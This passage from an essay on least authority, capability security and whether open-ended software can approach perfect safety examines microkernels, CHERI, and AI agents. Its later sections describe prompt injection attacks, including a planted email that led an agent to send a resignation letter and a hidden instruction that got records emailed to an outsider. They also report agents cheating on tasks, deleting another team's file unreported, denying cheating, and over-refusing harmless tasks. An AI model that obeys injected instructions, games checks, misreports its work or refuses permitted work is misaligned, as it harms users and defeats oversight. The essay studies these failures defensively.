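| 4 | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| No limit | 0% | 16.7% |

After four levels, further division achieves little. Removing 60% at each level instead of half lowers the limit from 17% to 14%, while halving the solid share lowers it from 17% to 9%. So once a system has a few levels, replacing old software and shrinking the trusted computing base may do more good than dividing authority further. Such a limit fits the milder reading of Duettmann and colleagues' claim.

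Nobody knows how to measure the shares, so the picture can't show where the floor is for any real system. Multiplying them is valid as long as each is a share of what the previous levels left, but later levels may not remove as much as earlier ones. The first restrictions take away access that a program never needed, such as a game's access to email. Some part of the program usually does need the access that remains.

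The levels can also fail together. An attacker who subverts the operating system's kernel gets all of the mail program's authority, however finely the program divides it. The picture includes the kernel as a solid box, but the box's size depends on the kernel's chance of failure, which nobody knows.

### CapDesk, Polaris and the DarpaBrowser

The programmer Marc Stiegler built three systems in the early 2000s to test whether people could comfortably use software with least authority. One of them, CapDesk, was a desktop written in E. When the user double-clicked a file, chose it from a list or dragged it onto a program, CapDesk gave the program access to that file. Users did only what an ordinary desktop requires and seldom had to answer an extra question.

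But CapDesk could protect users only from programs written for it. Polaris, an experimental system from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, extended the idea to existing Windows programs. It ran each program in a separate account with almost no authority, and gave it access to a file when the user opened that file. Miller and colleagues report that Polaris users regularly left macros switched on, since a malicious document could no longer do much. Polaris did not yet support dragging files, and it could not restrict parts of a program separately.

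The DarpaBrowser was a web browser for CapDesk that could use a plug-in its user had no reason to trust to display pages. David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed its security in 2002, with funding from DARPA. The review wasn't wholly independent, because Tribble had written papers with Miller. Miller and colleagues describe the browser as a proof of concept, not a practical product. The three systems show that designers can combine least authority with familiar ways of using a computer, but none of them was widely used for years while attackers looked for weaknesses.

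They also don't prevent the user's own mistakes. If picking a file grants access to it, a user can expose the wrong file by accident. Duettmann and colleagues note that fraudsters can trick people into handing over capabilities just as they trick them into revealing passwords. The fraudster then gets one file instead of the whole account, which greatly reduces the harm unless that file is the important one.

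### How much a smaller core would have helped Linux

Linux keeps device drivers, file systems and networking inside its kernel, so a fault in any of them can expose the whole computer. On a microkernel, these services run as separate programs with limited permissions. In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) estimated how much difference this would make by examining all 115 flaws in the Linux kernel that a public database rated critical as of late 2017.

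They imagined an operating system with all of Linux's functions, built on a microkernel, and a faultless application that needed the network, stored files and the display. For each flaw, two of them independently judged the worst that an attacker could then do to the application, and the third settled any disagreement. They could classify 112 of the flaws:

| Result with a microkernel | Flaws | Share |
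|---|---|---|
| The flaw no longer affects the application | 33 | 29% |
| The same, but only if the kernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| The attacker can only stop a service, such as networking | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

One of the flaws, in a driver for wireless accessories, could let an attacker crash the Linux kernel and perhaps take it over. If the driver ran as a separate program, it could communicate with the Wi-Fi service and little else, so the application would be safe. Another flaw was in the handling of memory pages, which any kernel must do itself. A microkernel could contain the same mistake, but a verified one such as seL4 could not. A flaw in a touchscreen driver would have remained critical, because the driver's hardware connection let an attacker replace the software that starts before the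 kernel.

Overall, Biggs and colleagues concluded that 96% of the flaws would no longer have been critical, with a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points. The result strongly supports least authority, but it describes a best case. Nobody had built the complete system, and the imagined application took precautions that most real ones don't, such as encrypting data before passing it to the file system. The new services would also have flaws, and attackers can combine flaws that are each harmless alone. Heiser has an interest in the conclusion because he is a leading developer of seL4.

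A small kernel can still be unsafe. Heiser points out that three commercial microkernel systems, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, have had critical vulnerabilities.

The main drawback is slower performance, because a request to a separate service makes the processor switch between programs. In slides for a talk, *Why change the kernel ...?* (2025), Heiser estimates the slowdown under a heavy load of 61,000 requests a second. If each request needs two extra round trips of 1,000 processor cycles each, they use 122 million cycles a second, or about 4% of what a 3-gigahertz processor core can do. Heiser calculated this from assumed figures rather than measuring a complete system.

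### Compartments in hardware

CHERI, a hardware design that the University of Cambridge and SRI International began in 2010, applies capabilities to individual pieces of memory. A CHERI processor requires a program to access memory through a reference that records which stretch of memory it covers and what the program may do there, whereas an ordinary processor lets the program use a number as the address. The hardware marks genuine references, so a program can't forge one or extend its range. Programmers can use these references to divide a program into compartments that can't reach one another's memory without permission.

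*CHERIoT RTOS* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an operating system built on this principle for cheap internet-connected devices. The test device ran a small program that flashed lights when it received a message over the network. Most of the code came from other developers. The device had 13 compartments and needed 243 kilobytes of memory in total. Moving a function into a new compartment took only about 83 bytes. A call from one compartment to another took 209 processor cycles on average, or about six millionths of a second on the slow test processor, compared with 6 cycles for an ordinary function call.

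Amar and colleagues also divided the trusted computing base. One part sets up the compartments when the device starts, then erases itself. A second, only 355 instructions long, switches between compartments. A third manages memory, and a fourth decides which task runs next. No part that keeps running can access all of the memory. A fault in the fourth part could stop the device from working, but couldn't by itself reveal the device's secrets. In the fractal picture, this makes a solid box smaller.

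They consider what their design would have done against an attack on liblzma, a software library that some Linux systems used for remote logins. An attacker had gained the right to publish new versions and hid malicious code in one. If liblzma had run in a separate compartment, that code could not have reached the memory of the encryption library it was meant to subvert. It could have tried to use the network, but the tool that assembles the device's software lists which compartments can do so, and the manufacturer could have an automatic check reject any version that requests network access for the first time. They did not test this in an experiment, and catching the new network access depends on the manufacturer having written the check.

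The design limits the effects of errors in a program's logic but doesn't prevent them. An attacker who can trigger a fault repeatedly may keep a compartment busy restarting. The protection also depends on developers to check what arrives from other compartments and write correct instructions for recovery.

Amar and colleagues found that their processor was about 21% slower on a standard benchmark than a similar one without CHERI. They attribute much of this to choices that keep the chip small. In *Sonata*, a set of slides on a related test board, van der Maas (2025) puts the extra chip area at 1%. He also gives an example in which developers reused 147,000 lines of existing network code unmodified and wrote 6,000 lines of new code around it.

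Larger systems have had more trouble. According to *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), programmers can recompile old C and C++ code for CHERI with few or no changes, though the hardware doesn't inherently protect against faults that an attacker physically induces in it. In *Biting the CHERI bullet*, Faily (2025) describes 15 teams that spent up to 12 months adapting software for British defence uses to an experimental CHERI computer. Some found the work trivial, but missing software, unstable tools and outdated instructions delayed many of them, and several had to scale back their plans.

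Teams also struggled to find adequate guidance on dividing software into compartments. None had explicitly set out to make its product secure. They expected the move to CHERI to improve security, and mostly tested whether the software still worked. Faily identified five ways a badly configured CHERI system could add vulnerabilities. Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026), in *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, found that compartments on two operating systems adapted to CHERI did not reliably contain malicious code. Even when hardware can enforce boundaries, the software still has to define them well.

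### Why few developers use the method

The survey *SoK* (2024) covers 211 research systems and 61 mainstream ones that divide software into compartments, and concludes that the technique is "still far from being a common engineering practice". CHERI chips have also been slow to arrive. Amar and colleagues, three of whom work for the company SCI Semiconductor, expected commercial processors of their design in 2025. In November 2026, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* still described the company as developing its CHERI products.

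Duettmann and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to incentives. Attackers prefer large targets, so a small company usually gains more from improving its product than from unusual security methods that its staff would have to learn. By the time the company is large enough to attract attackers, it has a lot of old code and enough money to live with the consequences. Its managers also have less to explain after an attack if the company followed the same practices as everyone else.

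They recommend running the world's old software inside confined boxes and replacing it gradually. Miller has worked for years on a version of this for JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. The result, SES, enforces object-capability rules and can still run much existing code. A confined program can't do much harm outside its box, but it can still damage whatever its users keep inside.

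### Limiting damage after something goes wrong

Even a program with the least possible authority can misuse what it has. Duettmann and colleagues therefore add reactive damage control, which means finding out what went wrong, identifying who was responsible, and withdrawing access or refusing further dealings.

Mainstream systems control access by keeping a list of the accounts that may use each file. Every action takes place under an account's name, so a log can show whose account deleted a file. But a program acts under its user's name with all the user's permissions, so the lists do little to prevent the deletion. Capabilities are better at prevention, but anyone who holds one can use it or pass it on, so the capability alone doesn't reveal who misused it. A design called Horton combines prevention with accountability by tracking who is responsible as programs pass capabilities to one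 another.

People can also take a capability back, if they planned for this when they gave it. Suppose Barb wants to lend a file to Alan's program for a week. She gives the program a reference to a small go-between that forwards each request to the file, rather than a reference to the file itself. When the week is over, she turns the go-between off. Alan's program can then no longer reach the file, and neither can any other program that got the reference from it.

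Miller and Shapiro note that researchers had claimed to prove that capability systems can't withdraw access. Those researchers considered only which permissions existed and treated every program as hostile, so they left out programs that enforce a policy, like Barb's go-between. The go-between can withdraw access, but it can't recall copies that Alan's program made during the week.

Machines can repair some damage without human help. On Amar and colleagues' test device, one compartment restarted in 0.27 seconds without rebooting the rest of the device, and the application then took about 12 seconds to reconnect to its server.

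Reactive measures work best when misbehaviour leaves evidence and the parties expect to deal with each other again. A courier company is careful with parcels because losing them would drive customers away. An anonymous attacker who needs to succeed only once has no such reason to hold back. Fast detection also helps when damage builds up over time. If a subverted program does €100 of damage a day, discovering it after three days instead of thirty reduces the loss from €3,000 to €300. Earlier discovery doesn't help if the program publishes the user's medical records in the first second.

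## AI agents as a test of the claim

AI agents closely fit the definition of an open-ended system. An agent combines a language model, which generates text and code, with tools for reading documents, searching the web, running programs and sending messages. A user may ask it to compare insurance policies and then repair a database, even though its developers listed neither task. Each web page or email it opens can also contain something the developers didn't foresee.

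AI agents provide a practical test of both halves of Duettmann and colleagues' claim. If perfect safety is unachievable, developers should be unable to promise it credibly, however much they improve their agents. If cooperative architectures work, limiting an agent's authority should reduce the harm it can do while leaving it useful.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the company's own browser agent. The user asked for an automatic out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent opened an email planted by an automated attacker, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

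SQL injection, an older attack on websites, looks similar. A visitor types a database command into a form that asks for a name, and the database carries it out. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending the visitor's entry through a separate channel, where the database never treats it as a command. A language model has no such channel, because it receives the user's request and the email as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next.

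For this reason the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully prevent prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing records was also a confused deputy, but designers could have fixed it, whereas they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and less harmful. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and advises against using language models where the remaining risk is intolerable. The post also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

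OpenAI wrote in the same month that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. An agent can encounter hostile instructions in an effectively unlimited range of emails, shared documents and web pages, so the company aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. It was no more optimistic in March 2026, when its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* reported that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on people. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases will rarely catch a polite and plausible request.

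A company has legal reasons not to promise perfection, so its reluctance is weak evidence by itself. The technical reason that both organisations give is stronger evidence, and it fits the milder reading of the claim, that the goal is clear but out of reach. However, the goal is less clear than this reading assumes, because whether an instruction is an attack depends on what the user wanted, and a specification written in advance can't determine that for every task. For example, if an email says "please send the form to payroll by Friday", an agent summarising the email should ignore the request, but an agent whose user told it to deal with the morning's email should perhaps carry it out.

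### CaMeL, an agent with limited authority

One simple safeguard is to give a language model that reads somebody's text only that person's privileges. David C attributes this idea to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent that reads a stranger's email could then do only what the user would let the stranger do. This is safe, but the agent could no longer read an invitation and add it to the user's calendar.

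CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, preserves more of the agent's usefulness. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the university ETH Zurich, published it in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing an agent between two language models, one of which plans while the other reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design and give a short plan as an example. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a discussion channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3 pm:

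1. The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but none of the messages in the channel. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to the reading model, which has no tools. That model returns only a value, in this case an address.
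4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The address gets a label showing that it came from untrusted messages.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the values and their labels against a policy. It then allows or blocks the action.

CaMeL calls the labels capabilities. They record facts about a piece of data, whereas an object capability gives its holder the right to use something.

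The planning model sets the possible steps before anyone's messages can influence them. A hostile message can't make the agent delete a file if the plan has no step for deleting files. This guarantee doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

A hostile message can still corrupt the data. If an attacker writes in the channel that Bob has a new address, the reading model may return the attacker's address, and the plan will send the message there. A policy can forbid sending messages to any address from an untrusted source, but it will also block genuine addresses from that source, so the user would have to supply them some other way. Somebody has to write such a policy for each kind of action, and a new task may need one that nobody has written.

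Untrusted data can also influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. If the plan is to accept an invitation when the date is free and decline it otherwise, a false date can change the reply. CaMeL's labels also don't catch every leak. Suppose a plan sends a reminder only if a confidential file contains a certain name. Someone who gets no reminder learns that the name is missing, although no text from the file has left the computer. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes leaks of this kind, which occur when CaMeL fails to label information because the plan did not take a particular branch. It also points out that CaMeL has no proof of soundness, meaning a proof that the design always enforces what it is supposed to, and proposes a formal system that has one.

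### The protection CaMeL gives and what it costs

AgentDojo is a standard set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, report that CaMeL protected agents on it substantially better than filtering their tools or marking untrusted text, at a comparatively modest cost in usefulness. They then adapted the tasks for groups of agents, in which a coordinating agent gives jobs to specialised ones. They tried 949 combinations of a task and an attack on each of five models, and counted how often the attacker succeeded:

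| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the attacks that succeeded against individually protected agents did so at the boundary between two agents. In a separate demonstration, the researchers asked three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applications. One agent fetched the records from a database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the records to an outsider. The coordinating agent kept the records away from its own planning model but included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed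 the data to the outsider.

This is another case where combining safe parts produces an unsafe system. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that a group of two or more such agents always has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data and users can combine the tools freely. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates instructions from data when one agent calls another. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. The second agent receives that material separately, as labelled data that its planning model can't see.

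The zeros in the table are less informative than the design. A result of zero in 949 trials is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%, and that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. GPT-5.5 resisted all of those attacks without CaMeL, yet Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against calling it immune. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, and reported in its *Latest News* in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt injection attacks on 13 leading models, and none of the models resisted them all. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee about the agents' steps comes from an argument about the design, so it doesn't depend on which attacks the testers chose. However, it requires the interpreter to work correctly, and it covers only the choice of steps. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their experiments without policies on data.

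CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On 112 professional tasks, putting it in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and extending it to the group lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 points and less than one point. More capable models seem to lose less under the restrictions, although the pattern isn't perfectly regular.

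Much of the loss comes from having to plan without seeing the data. The planning model needs the format of each tool's output in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this to the tool descriptions. Some requests don't allow a fixed plan. If a user says "do whatever this letter from the tax office requires", the steps depend on the letter, which the planning model can't access. CaMeL accepts an open-ended range of requests but limits how much the agent can change its plan partway through.

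Caution can also make a model less useful. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the adapted AgentDojo test even when the material it read contained no attack, perhaps because it associated features of the test environment with attacks.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so it may catch a flawed plan late. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, an agent helps a company's security staff investigate alerts, and the policy requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan omits the approval, CaMeL will block the disconnection, but only after the agent has spent time and money on all the earlier steps.

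Their extension, CaMeLoT, doesn't let the agent use any tools until its whole plan passes a check. It translates the plan into a diagram of the possible states and the steps between them, and a program called a model checker looks for any path that violates a rule. If there is one, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan, for instance by adding a request for approval. To keep the diagram finite, the check allows a loop to repeat any number of times, so it may reject a safe plan because of repetitions that would never occur.

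CaMeLoT can also enforce rules that a monitor can't, such as "every incident ticket that the agent opens must eventually be closed". The model checker examines the plan before it runs and can reject it if, on some path, the agent never closes a ticket it opened. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python with no arbitrary loops, so CaMeLoT avoids the undecidability that affects programs in general. But the check covers only the plan's steps, so an agent that closes a ticket without resolving the incident still obeys the rule.

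### Failure rates that fall without reaching zero

Agents also fail without an attacker. An agent that reward hacks, or cheats, passes the check on its work without doing the work properly, or reaches its goal by crossing a boundary it should respect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

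In December 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published cheating rates for 20 models, based on 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The range shows that developers can greatly reduce cheating. But an agent that cheats in 0.8% of its tasks, independently each time, has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

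The 0.8% is an average over Gray Swan's scenarios, and a user's own tasks may be very different. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%, but a user whose work resembled that one scenario would see it cheat one time in five. The average also gives a trivial shortcut the same weight as deleting another team's file. The statistical uncertainty is considerable too, with Faisal reporting a margin of 1.2% to 7.8% around Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%. A low cheating rate also doesn't imply safety in other respects, since Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's but ranked among the strongest against prompt injection. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

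Measured rates also depend on how well testers detect cheating. The American standards agency NIST, which searched records of earlier tests, warns that its detection tool may have missed some cases. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) contrasts NIST's finding of cheating in 0.3% of the records of one cybersecurity test with a closer audit of 22 models, in which 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating. The two figures cover different models and kinds of run, but the gap is still large. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on similar tasks in 2026. Most of them would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

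Telling agents not to cheat helps only partly. Kouremetis found that the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still completed some tasks by cheating, and some instructions made four models cheat more. Agents also turned from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, likewise reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that agents sometimes disregard such instructions even while mentioning them in their written reasoning.

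Changing what agents can do worked better in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that scored the work. Simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7%), which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before, so these changes, unlike CaMeL's restrictions, did not measurably reduce their usefulness. This is good evidence for the positive half of Duettmann and colleagues' claim, because blocking a shortcut removes access that agents don't need to do the task honestly.

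But the improvement applied to shortcuts someone had anticipated. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A low rate of cheating on today's work is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on harder work.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety, which would give stronger assurance than falling failure rates can. It points out that OpenAI's staff and outside experts examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory helped bring that rate below 0.4%.

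The guarantee has three components. A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

A household robot might be required never to hit anyone faster than walking pace. Its world model would cover the motors, the brakes, the floor and the ways people move. The verifier would have to prove that the robot stays below that speed near people in every situation the model allows. If the model contains only dry floors and a wet floor doubles the braking distance, the robot can still injure someone even though the proof is valid.

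Dalrymple and colleagues don't promise perfect safety, because their guarantee always depends on the world model. They give a simple formula for that dependence. Suppose the verifier has proved the system safe according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Over n steps, the system then stays safe with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90% for 1,000 steps but practically zero for 100,000. The system may do much better, but nobody has proved that it will. For a system that runs indefinitely, the guarantee stays above zero only if the error probabilities have a finite sum.

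### Whether anyone can complete the model and the specification

The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. For open-ended tasks, nobody can list these effects, and the world may be too complicated to model well enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This works for recognised uncertainty, such as the range of friction on different floors. It doesn't help with a danger the modellers have left out, unless they have a sound limit on how often such omissions happen.

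Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can pose a serious danger to humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world. If such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. But a guarantee has to cover every route to harm, not just the one working route that a harmful plan needs. The system's knowledge may also take a form that people can't inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable.

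Their way around this is to allow for everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. The household robot's model could allow for a person moving in any direction at up to 3 metres a second. If the robot takes half a second to stop, it would have to stay at least 1.5 metres away, plus its own braking distance. The proof then holds whatever the person decides. The method suits the robot because physics limits what a person can do in half a second. There is no comparable limit on how someone may respond to an email sent by an assistant. If the model allows for every possible response, some will be harmful, so the verifier will reject every email.

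The specification raises the problem of missing specifications again. Dalrymple and colleagues arrange specifications on a scale whose highest level encodes everything humans might want in every context. They accept that specifications become harder to write as tasks become more general, and that "harm" has disputed borderline cases. Engineers can substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but an AI system may then reduce complaints by making the complaint form hard to find. Learning preferences from data doesn't solve the problem either, because even unlimited data usually fits several different sets of preferences.

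Dalrymple and colleagues answer that other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what a system should do, and that AI can help to write it by proposing rules, criticising them and finding cases where two versions conflict. They also recommend starting with narrow guarantees that don't need a definition of harm, such as a guarantee that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain pathogens. It is fair to say that a shared difficulty is no objection to one approach in particular. But this doesn't weaken Duettmann and colleagues' claim that no approach can make open-ended software perfectly safe.

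The proposal's best answer to unfamiliar conditions is a fallback. In the self-driving car example, a monitor checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and maintains a smaller set of safety rules that depends on weaker assumptions. The car can slow down and stop. An assistant can also stop and ask its user, but if it did so whenever a task was new, it would no longer be open-ended in practice.

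The agents of 2026 contain small parts of this programme. CaMeLoT's verifier checks each plan against rules written in a formal language, but CaMeLoT models only the agent's use of tools, not what happens in the world afterwards. CaMeL's guarantee against added steps needs no world model, because it holds whatever the untrusted messages contain. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications that hold in all possible worlds highest on their scale for world models. Such specifications can give very strong guarantees, but only about what the software does, and harm to people usually depends on what happens next.

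### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024, the verifier was also a serious obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised labour, and they expected AI to take over much of that work. AI models now write large numbers of proofs that a computer can check, as OpenAI's release of October 2026 showed.

This largely answers the objection that guarantees take too much work, but not the objection that the world model and the specification are incomplete. A proof can't reveal a danger that both leave out. It may not even reveal an obvious mistake, as the misstated version of Goldbach's conjecture showed.

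Faster proofs do let engineers respond sooner to a new danger. seL4's first proof took 11 person-years, too much work to repeat for every new kind of task. If AI can produce a comparable proof in a day, engineers can correct a specification after an accident and have a verified program the next morning. They can also apply Rushby's check to every draft of a specification, trying to prove statements that ought to follow from it. People would still have to decide which statements ought to follow, and they may not know for a task that nobody has tried before.

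## What it can mean to approach perfect safety

Engineers who correct a specification after each new danger make progress of some kind. Whether they approach perfect safety depends on what "approach" means. Duettmann and colleagues use the word in two ways within a few lines. They deny that perfect safety is an ideal to approach, then write that people "can approach building cooperative architectures" in ways that reduce the risks, where the word only means going about a job. Separating the possible meanings makes their claim easier to test:

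| Meaning of "approach" | What it requires | Position of Duettmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tends to zero | With enough effort, designers can get the risk below any level they choose | Deny it |
| The total stays finite | The risks of all future problems add up to a finite number | Deny it by implication |
| Improvement without an end point | Each version is safer than the last, with no final version in view | Affirm it |
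| Same usefulness at less risk | Each version does all the work of the last one, at lower risk | Affirm it |
| Less risk per act of cooperation | The expected harm from an average request falls | Affirm it |

### Reducing the risk towards zero

If repairs to an assistant program halve its existing risk each year while new uses keep adding more, its total risk levels off above zero, even though the risk from any one kind of task tends to zero.

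The total would tend to zero if the starting risk also fell with each new kind of task and itself tended to zero. Duettmann and colleagues, on the milder reading of their claim, therefore predict that this won't happen. They offer no measurements, but the finding that AI models cheat more on harder versions of familiar tasks somewhat supports this prediction.

Designers can reach zero risk immediately by building an assistant that refuses every request. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, accepts in its guide *ALARP "at a glance"* that the only way to eliminate an activity's risk entirely is to stop the activity. A useful definition of approaching perfect safety therefore has to account for the work the system does.

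Software has a chance of never failing only if its total risk over all future problems is finite, which is even harder to achieve. An endless series can have a finite sum only if its terms tend to zero, so anyone who denies that the risk of new problems tends to zero must also deny that the total is finite. A company could try to keep the total finite by setting a lifetime budget for expected harm. If the budget were €100 and the company spent half of what remained each year, it could spend €50 in the first year but only about 5 cents in the eleventh. The assistant would have to turn away nearly all new work unless its safety improved just as quickly.

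### Improvement that goes nowhere

A company can improve its assistant every year without approaching anything. Suppose three versions carry these risks per thousand requests:

| Version | Email | Travel | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1 | €2 | €3 |
| B | €3 | €1 | €2 |
| C | €2 | €3 | €1 |

The company starts with version A. When its customers start using the assistant mainly for travel, the company switches to B. A year later they mostly make payments, so it switches to C, and when email becomes the main work, it switches again. Each switch makes the current work safer, but the third brings the company back to version A.

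Open-ended software can avoid undoing earlier safety gains by adopting a new version only if that version is at least as safe on every earlier kind of task and safer on at least one. Programmers do something similar when they rerun old tests after each change. Even then, the risk may keep falling forever without getting close to zero.

If a system must also stay as useful as before, safety improvements that come from refusing requests don't count. The changes in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that blocked shortcuts met this standard, because the agents cheated much less and completed as many tasks as before. CaMeL's restrictions did not, because agents completed fewer tasks, although a user with secrets to protect may happily accept that loss.

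Designers can sometimes recognise this kind of improvement without listing any harms. If the new version does the same work with only part of the old version's authority, it can't damage anything the old version couldn't, so the worst it can do is no worse than before. The average result may still be worse if the old version used the extra authority to prevent harm, as a backup program does when it reads all the user's files.

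### Whether an unreachable goal can be rational

If perfect safety is out of reach, aiming for it may seem pointless. In 2005 the philosophers Edvardsson and Hansson, in *When is a goal rational?*, proposed a way to decide such questions. People set goals to help bring something about, so a goal is rational to the extent that having it helps. They argue that a goal does this best if it is:

- **precise**, so that people know what to aim for;
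- **evaluable**, so that they can tell how far they have come;
- **approachable**, so that they can get closer to it;
- **motivating**, so that they want to.

A goal can meet each criterion to a varying degree. Rosencrantz (2006) points out in *Rational policy goals* that a goal can be approachable without being achievable. His example is Vision Zero, which Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997 and which aims for nobody to die or be seriously injured in road traffic.

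Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) write in *Vision Zero* that critics have most often called Vision Zero irrational. They reply by comparing it with freedom and justice, which people pursue without expecting to achieve completely. Rosencrantz finds that the goal meets all four criteria at least minimally but has weaknesses. It is precise about the direction and the end point but has no date, so the government can always replace a missed interim target with an easier one. It also combines deaths with serious injuries without a rule for weighing them against each other. In the early years deaths fell while serious injuries did not, so nobody could tell from the goal alone whether Sweden had come closer to it.

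He leaves open whether the goal motivates people. Harder goals usually make people try harder, until the goals are so hard that people give up. When Roos and Nyberg interviewed 20 Swedish local politicians in 2005, most of them considered Vision Zero important but unrealistic. Some saw no sense in an impossible goal, while others thought no other goal was morally acceptable.

### What happened on Swedish roads

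Vision Zero started badly. The first interim target was to halve annual deaths from 540 to 270 by 2007, but 440 people died in 2005. In *The vision thing*, Andersson and Pettersson set out to explain why the policy had failed to reach its goals for ten years.

The later record is much better. The government aimed for at most 220 deaths in 2020, and 204 people died that year, although the pandemic may have reduced the number. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026) reports 203 deaths for 2025, the fewest since the Second World War. That is 62% below the starting figure of 540, though the count has excluded suicides since 2010, which explains a small part of the fall. Sweden also had the lowest road death rate in the European Union in 2025, with 19 deaths per million people compared with an average of about 43, according to The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths fell 3% in 2025 but stark gaps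 remain* (2026).

People can get a long way towards zero road deaths. It is less clear how much the goal itself contributed. Trafikverket, the Swedish transport administration, attributes the fall in deaths among car drivers to better roads and safer cars, which other countries have also gained. It expects difficulty meeting the interim targets for 2030, and it reports that serious injuries among cyclists are increasing.

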